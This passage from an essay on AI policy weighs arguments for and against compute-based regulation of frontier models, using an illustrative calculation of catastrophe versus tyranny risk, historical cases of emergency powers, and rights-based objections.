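Howard argues partly that developing a model cannot do harm, because a model is harmless until someone uses it. But developers use new models internally before releasing them, and thieves can use stolen weights immediately, so a rule that covers only public applications may take effect too late. It is also doubtful that a well-meaning majority can always protect itself, since one attacker with a new pathogen may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Howard's objection to concentrated power is still strong against licences, but a reporting rule need not stop anyone from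 training a model or publishing its weights.

He also argues that compute limits can't be enforced without monitoring personal computers, because gamers could pool their graphics cards over the internet. At the speed assumed earlier for a gaming card, 40,000 cards would need a year to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, even if slow home connections caused no delay. That is conceivable, but the cards' limited memory and the slow connections make it impractical for now, and recruiting so many volunteers in secret would be hard.

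Finally, Howard thought there was time to wait. He cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%, which looks far too confident after three more years of rapid progress.

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, prefers continuous communication and cooperation among countries, developers and professional bodies. According to the R Street Institute's summary of his study, he considers a worldwide AI regulator unwise and unlikely to work, because no major power will give up advanced AI while its adversaries pursue it. But he accepts that treaties can help limit some malicious uses, as they have with nuclear and chemical weapons.

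If Thierer is right that the major powers will never accept a worldwide regulator, such a body is also an unlikely source of tyranny. His argument is weaker against national rules, which do not need a rival's consent, although a country may fear falling behind if it adopts them alone. The kind of cooperation he recommends could spread warnings quickly, but it gives no one the power to stop a developer who ignores them.

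In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, which means strengthening society's defences in many places so that it can absorb attacks and accidents. They argue that drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

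Their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, describes non-proliferation as brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. In a short commentary, Downes quotes the follow-up's three signs of an "extraordinary" intervention: it tends to restrict activity because of anticipated harms, burden people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal processes of government. The June 2026 order to Anthropic fits this description fairly well, but a law passed by Congress that required reports of training runs above 10^26 FLOP would hardly fit it at all. Such a law might even serve one of the two researchers' aims, since they call for governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty about AI.

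The main objection to resilience is that it requires far more people to act than non-proliferation does. A government can inspect twenty clusters more easily than it can improve the security of every hospital and water company. Resilience also works best against harms that arrive gradually or leave time to recover. If a single failure could be irreversible, as many people fear with superintelligence, society would have no chance to learn from it. Nobody knows which kind of danger AI will turn out to be, but better defences would be useful in either case and would restrict liberty little.

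### A comparison with invented numbers

A rough calculation can show which disagreements matter. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and that a compute regime would cut this risk by 30%, or 3 percentage points. Suppose also that lasting tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe. Before ordinary costs, the regime breaks even if it adds

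3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 percentage points

to the risk of tyranny. If it adds 2 points, the benefit is worth 3 points and the harm only 1. If it adds 10, the harm is worth 5 points and the regime does more harm than good. Ordinary costs, such as slower medical research, reduce the margin. If they are as bad as half a point of catastrophe risk, the break-even figure falls from 6 points to 5.

The table shows the break-even increase in the risk of tyranny under other assumptions, still with a 30% cut and before ordinary costs.

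| Risk of catastrophe without the regime | Tyranny half as bad | Tyranny equally bad | Tyranny twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.15 points |
| 10% | 6 points | 3 points | 1.5 points |
| 30% | 18 points | 9 points | 4.5 points |

Caplan's estimates for a world with a single government and a world in which the number of countries does not fall differ by almost 25 percentage points, more than any figure in the table. The comparison is rough, because his estimates cover at least a thousand years and do not predict the effect of any particular treaty. Someone who agrees with Howard that compute limits are unenforceable would expect them to reduce the risk of catastrophe by almost nothing, and so would consider even a slight increase in the risk of tyranny too much.

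The calculation also has to include the risk of tyranny that unregulated AI might make possible, such as through AI-assisted coups. Suppose this risk is 8% and the regime removes a quarter of it, or 2 percentage points. If the regime's own powers add 5 points, the risk of tyranny rises by 3 points. If tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe, that increase is as bad as 1.5 points of catastrophe risk, so the regime still does more good than harm.

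If the regime's powers add only 1 percentage point to the risk of tyranny, that risk still falls overall, and the regime is worthwhile before ordinary costs are counted, however bad tyranny is and however small the risk of catastrophe. People who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and people who put it at 30% could then both support the regime. But if the regime raises the risk of tyranny by a net 5 points, and tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe, the regime is worthwhile only when the risk of catastrophe is above about 8%, so the two groups will disagree.

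Whether people must first agree on how dangerous AI is therefore depends on whether regulation would raise or lower the overall risk of tyranny. Unlike the danger itself, this effect depends largely on how the legislature writes the law. Independent inspectors who could enter government clusters as well as private ones might reduce the risk, while a shutdown switch controlled by the president alone would probably increase it.

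### Do emergency powers go away?

The risk of tyranny also depends on how long the powers last. Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow during crises and shrink afterwards, but remain larger than they would otherwise have been. Officials and the people who benefit from new programmes defend them, courts have already accepted the new powers, and the public gets used to them.

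Britain's wartime identity cards outlasted the emergency that justified them. In September 1939, Parliament set up a national register and required people to have cards, mainly for conscription, security and rationing. Officials found many other uses for the register. In December 1950, a policeman stopped a motorist named Clarence Willcock, who refused to show his card. The judges who heard his appeal in 1951 upheld his conviction but criticised the police for demanding cards routinely. The government abolished the cards in February 1952, almost seven years after the war in Europe ended, but the register remained in use as the basis of the National Health Service's central patient register. Britain remained a democracy throughout, so an emergency measure can persist without leading to tyranny.

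Supporters of early regulation reply that waiting may lead to harsher rules later. Bostrom suggests that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one during a crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue for investing in resilience now to avoid more burdensome restrictions later.

Genetic engineering offers some support for this view. In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar in California, the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in 1976 for the research it funded. In 1977, Congress considered several bills that would have regulated private laboratories too, but passed none. The institutes began to relax the guidelines at the end of 1978, as evidence grew that the risks were smaller than people had feared. That evidence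 and the scientists' lobbying may have done as much to defeat the bills as the guidelines did. No disaster occurred, so the case cannot show how Congress would have reacted to one.

Britain's register left behind information about almost everyone, while the DNA guidelines mainly left committees and procedures for laboratories. An early rule is safer if a harsher government could make little use of it. A requirement to report the largest training runs creates only a short list of companies, but a shutdown switch in every AI chip would let that government disable anyone's AI chips. Bostrom himself quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that a surveillance system used properly for years would still be hard to dismantle and dangerous in the wrong hands.

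### Liberties that no calculation can outweigh

Some philosophers object to including liberty in such a calculation at all. John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that justice gives each person an inviolability that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), described rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. On this view, a government may not violate one person's rights even to prevent others from committing more violations of the same kind.

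Bostrom predicts that if nuclear weapons were easy to make, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter after a few great cities had been destroyed. If each plotter would have killed 100,000 people, this policy would save a thousand lives for every innocent prisoner, and it would probably pass a cost-benefit test. Someone who accepts side constraints would object that each prisoner has a separate life, and that benefits to other people do not compensate the prisoner for being jailed.

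The strictest version of this view is hard to accept because it would forbid jailing one innocent person even to save civilisation. Nozick left open whether a government may violate rights to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Many philosophers who believe in rights would allow an exception for a large enough disaster, but someone then has to decide whether the danger is real. Judge Warren's reasoning in the *Progressive* case shows how easily an official can make that exception on uncertain evidence.

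Human-rights law treats some rights as absolute and lets governments limit others. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, governments may suspend some protections for privacy and free expression during a war or other emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. They may never use torture or slavery.

Few people who consider some rights inviolable would include a company's freedom to run 100,000 AI chips without telling anyone. They have much stronger reasons to protect private life at home and the freedom to study and publish. They could therefore accept inspections of large clusters but reject the freedom tag or MIRI's restrictions on research, even if a calculation of harms and benefits favoured those measures.

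Rights can also support regulation. If a training run might kill people who never agreed to the risk, the developer may be violating their rights, whatever benefits it expects. But driving a car also puts strangers at risk without their consent, and hardly anyone thinks that violates their rights. A theory of rights therefore needs a limit on how much risk people may impose on each other, and philosophers have not agreed on one.
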